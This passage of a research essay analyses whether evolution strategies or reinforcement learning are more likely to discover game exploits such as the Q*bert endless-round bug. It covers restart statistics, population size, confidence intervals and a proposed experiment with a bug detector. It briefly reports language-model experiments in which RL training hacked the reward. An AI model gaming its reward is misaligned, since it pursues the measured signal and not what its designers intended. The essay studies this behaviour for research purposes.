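$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{2/10} \approx 8\%,$$

and all three runs would reach the two-hour mark without it 78 per cent of the time. The Freiburg result is therefore what one would expect if extra hours simply added more attempts. It is equally compatible with a search that first had to become good at Q\*bert, although all three networks were already scoring at least 5,850 points, enough for a finished pyramid, at the first checkpoint.

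With the same number of processors and hours, the group's copy of OpenAI ES did not find the bug in three runs. Other settings can matter more than the amount of computation. After about a billion frames, the copy's best network scored 56 times as much in Q\*bert as OpenAI's original version. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to their fixed limit on episode length.

### Longer runs, larger populations and more restarts

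A research group can use extra computation for longer runs, more candidates per update, or more runs from new random starting points. The Freiburg checkpoints test only the effect of longer runs.

More runs make it more likely that somebody sees an exploit, even if the method's tendency to find it stays the same. If each run finds the bug with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

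$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

| Chance per run | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 33% | 33% | 70% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If each run had a 5 per cent chance of finding the Q\*bert bug, the Freiburg group's 18 canonical ES runs would have had a 60 per cent chance of finding it at least once, while a group that trained one network per game would have had a 5 per cent chance. RL papers of the time often reported few runs. Dabney and colleagues, for example, used a single run per game for their test scores, though they averaged their training curves over three. Some of the apparent difference between evolution and RL could therefore come from how many networks each group trained and watched.

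Whether restarts use computation better than longer runs depends on how discoveries happen. Three runs of ten hours use as much computation as 15 runs of two hours. If the bug is equally likely to turn up in any hour, both plans have a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If a network needs more than two hours of practice before it can find the bug, the 15 short runs will miss it. If runs tend to settle early into a strategy that rules the bug out, as most Seaquest runs settled at the bottom of the sea, the 15 short runs are the better choice.

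A larger population makes each update more likely to include a candidate that triggers a bug, but it doesn't find more bugs per game played. Suppose one candidate in a thousand triggers the bug. An update with 798 candidates then has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one such candidate, compared with 8 per cent for an update with 80. But ten updates of 80 involve about as many games as one update of 798, and are about as likely to include such a candidate.

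A small population may even be better at retaining a rare exploit. If canonical ES kept the best 5 of 80 candidates instead of the best 50 of 798, the top candidate's share of the weight would rise from 8.2 to 46 per cent. The search would then move much further towards a candidate that had one lucky game, which could mean learning the bug or just following noise.

It is therefore plausible that extra computation made exploits more likely, if that means longer training. There is no evidence that the large population made them more likely. Extra restarts would explain why someone saw the bug, but they would not make any single run more likely to find it.

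### What RL does with more experience

Horgan and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation more cleanly than anyone has for evolution strategies. They trained Ape-X for 35 hours on six games, with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 cores running the games. The number of learning updates did not depend on the number of cores, so only the amount of experience changed. Scores improved consistently as the number of cores grew.

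More cores also meant that the stored experience was more recent, so the team tested whether this explained the improvement. It used 32 cores and stored every experience eight times, which replaced old data as quickly as 256 cores would, but the scores were still lower. The team argues that more players with different habits are more likely to find a promising new course of action, which the algorithm then concentrates on. The same process could lead an RL agent to a bug.

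The design of Ape-X also weakens one reason to expect RL to miss long, exact sequences. Each core takes random actions at its own fixed rate, from 40 per cent of decisions down to 0.07 per cent. At the lowest rate, 82 per cent of games would pass 20 seconds without a random action, compared with 5 per cent for an agent that acts at random 1 per cent of the time. (The cores do copy new weights from the learner every 400 frames, so their behaviour can still change during a game.)

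*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that RL agents find bugs without evolution. It describes a test level in which one wall lacked the data that makes it solid. A conventional scripted character followed its navigation map around the wall, while the RL agent quickly learned to walk through it. In another level, agents had to jump onto two thin ledges to reach a goal, and they succeeded only at the end of training. Longer training thus also helped RL reach difficult places, though the easy exploit did not require much of it.

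Finding bugs depends on the player's skill as well as the number of attempts. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) describes an experiment with artificial bugs in Ms. Pac-Man and CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. The researchers counted how many of 1,000 games triggered the bugs. A player that acted at random rarely found any, partly because it lost quickly. In CartPole, two RL agents each found at least one of the two bugs in many games, but triggering both in one game was hard because the cart had to go far to one side and then the other without dropping the pole.

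In Q\*bert, QR-DQN-1 probably used the endless round in one of its two published training runs. It had DQN's budget of 200 million frames, about a twenty-eighth of the estimate for the Freiburg run, and a similar number of network operations. If the agent found the bug, this is a serious counterexample to the third premise, because RL needed far fewer frames. The regular tests during training, which totaled about 100 million frames, also gave Dabney and colleagues more chances to notice a high score.

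The language-model experiments of Qiu and colleagues are also some evidence against the third premise, since RL sometimes hacked the reward while the evolution strategy, with the same number of answers per update, did not. But in the paper's main task, an arithmetic puzzle, the evolution strategy usually needed less than a fifth as many training examples as RL to reach the same performance, the opposite of what OpenAI found with Atari games. So which method needs more data can depend on the task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* points out that most of Qiu and colleagues' study relied on a single dataset.

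### One run in three

The Freiburg group trained no RL agents. Under equal conditions, it compared only canonical ES, which found the bug in one of three runs, with its copy of OpenAI ES, which found it in none of three. Three RL runs that missed the bug would have matched the OpenAI ES result, so they would not have shown that RL is less likely than ES to find it.

A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The exact interval is 0.8 to 91 per cent for one success in three and 0 to 71 per cent for none in three, so the two overlap from 0.8 to 71 per cent.

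Fisher's exact test asks how often a difference at least this large would arise if both methods were equally likely to find the bug. One of the six runs found it, and three of the six used canonical ES. If the method made no difference, the successful run would have been one of those three half the time:

$$p = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5 .$$

Researchers normally want a p-value below 0.05, which this experiment could not have produced. Even if all three canonical ES runs had found the bug and no others had, p would have been exactly 0.05 if the test looked for a difference in one direction only, and 0.10 if it allowed for either direction.

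If none of the other 15 canonical ES runs found the bug, counting them makes the rate one in 18, with an interval from 0.1 to 27 per cent. Those runs kept different numbers of candidates, though, so they are not strictly repeats.

An experiment would need about 30 runs per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of one third and 5 per cent at the usual 0.05 level. An exact test, which is stricter with small numbers, would need about 36. With 30 runs each, one method would find the bug about ten times and the other once or twice. If the rates were one third and one sixth, the experiment would need about 105 runs per method.

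### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment needs two RL groups, one with the same number of frames as the evolution strategy and one with the same number of network operations, because a single group can't match both. An evolution strategy uses nearly all its operations to choose actions. An RL agent that played the same 5.6 billion frames would use the same 1.4 billion operations just to play, before any learning. With DQN's usual amount of learning, it would need about 35 billion.

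The following groups would test all three premises, with 36 runs in each.

| Group | Game frames per run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical ES, Freiburg settings | 5.6 billion | How often the bug turns up |
| Canonical ES, a fifth as long | 1.1 billion | Longer training |
| Canonical ES, a fifth as many candidates | 1.1 billion | Larger populations |
| QR-DQN, equal frames | 5.6 billion | RL with as much play |
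| QR-DQN, equal operations | 220 million | RL with as much network computation |

The three evolution groups would take about 200,000 processor-hours, slightly more than the original comparison across eight games. The RL group with equal frames would need the most computation. It could use an agent like Ape-X, which learns less from each frame than DQN does and so needs fewer operations.

Every group should have the same network, the same time limit, full games with all lives, and the same treatment of rewards. Clipping rewards for only one method, or ending its episodes at each lost life, would mix the effects of the budget and the rules. All final networks should also play with and without sticky actions, to distinguish memorised sequences from strategies that respond to the game.

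A program would have to detect the bug, since nobody can view billions of frames. It could flag any game in which the score rises by more than 6,200 points (two full bonuses) without a new pyramid. To detect the jump with Coily, it could check for a 500-point reward after Q\*bert leaves the pyramid without a disc, then record whether the number of lives changed.

*OCAtari* (2023) describes a tool that lists the objects on the screen, including Q\*bert's cubes, discs, enemies and remaining lives. Almost every cube it reported was correct in games played at random, but only about three-quarters were in games played by DQN, a better player. The blinking pyramid of the endless round might cause more errors, so the detector should rely mainly on the score and the console's memory.

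It should also record any very large negative reward, which *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* recommends treating as a sign that the software has misread the score counter. The researchers could then replay flagged games in a current version of Stella to rule out faults in the older emulator.

For each run, the detector should record when any training game first triggers the bug and when the trained network first uses it in a test. Both times are needed because a method may trigger the bug often without learning to use it, or learn it after triggering it once. Recording these times in both frames and operations would also let readers compare the methods by either measure and show whether discoveries come at a steady rate or only after a network has learned to play well.

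Even a clear result would apply to only one bug in one game. Planting artificial bugs, as the load-testing researchers did, would let experimenters test exploits that require one unusual action, a long exact sequence of actions, or skill at the game. They would know where each bug was, so they could also count the runs that missed it.
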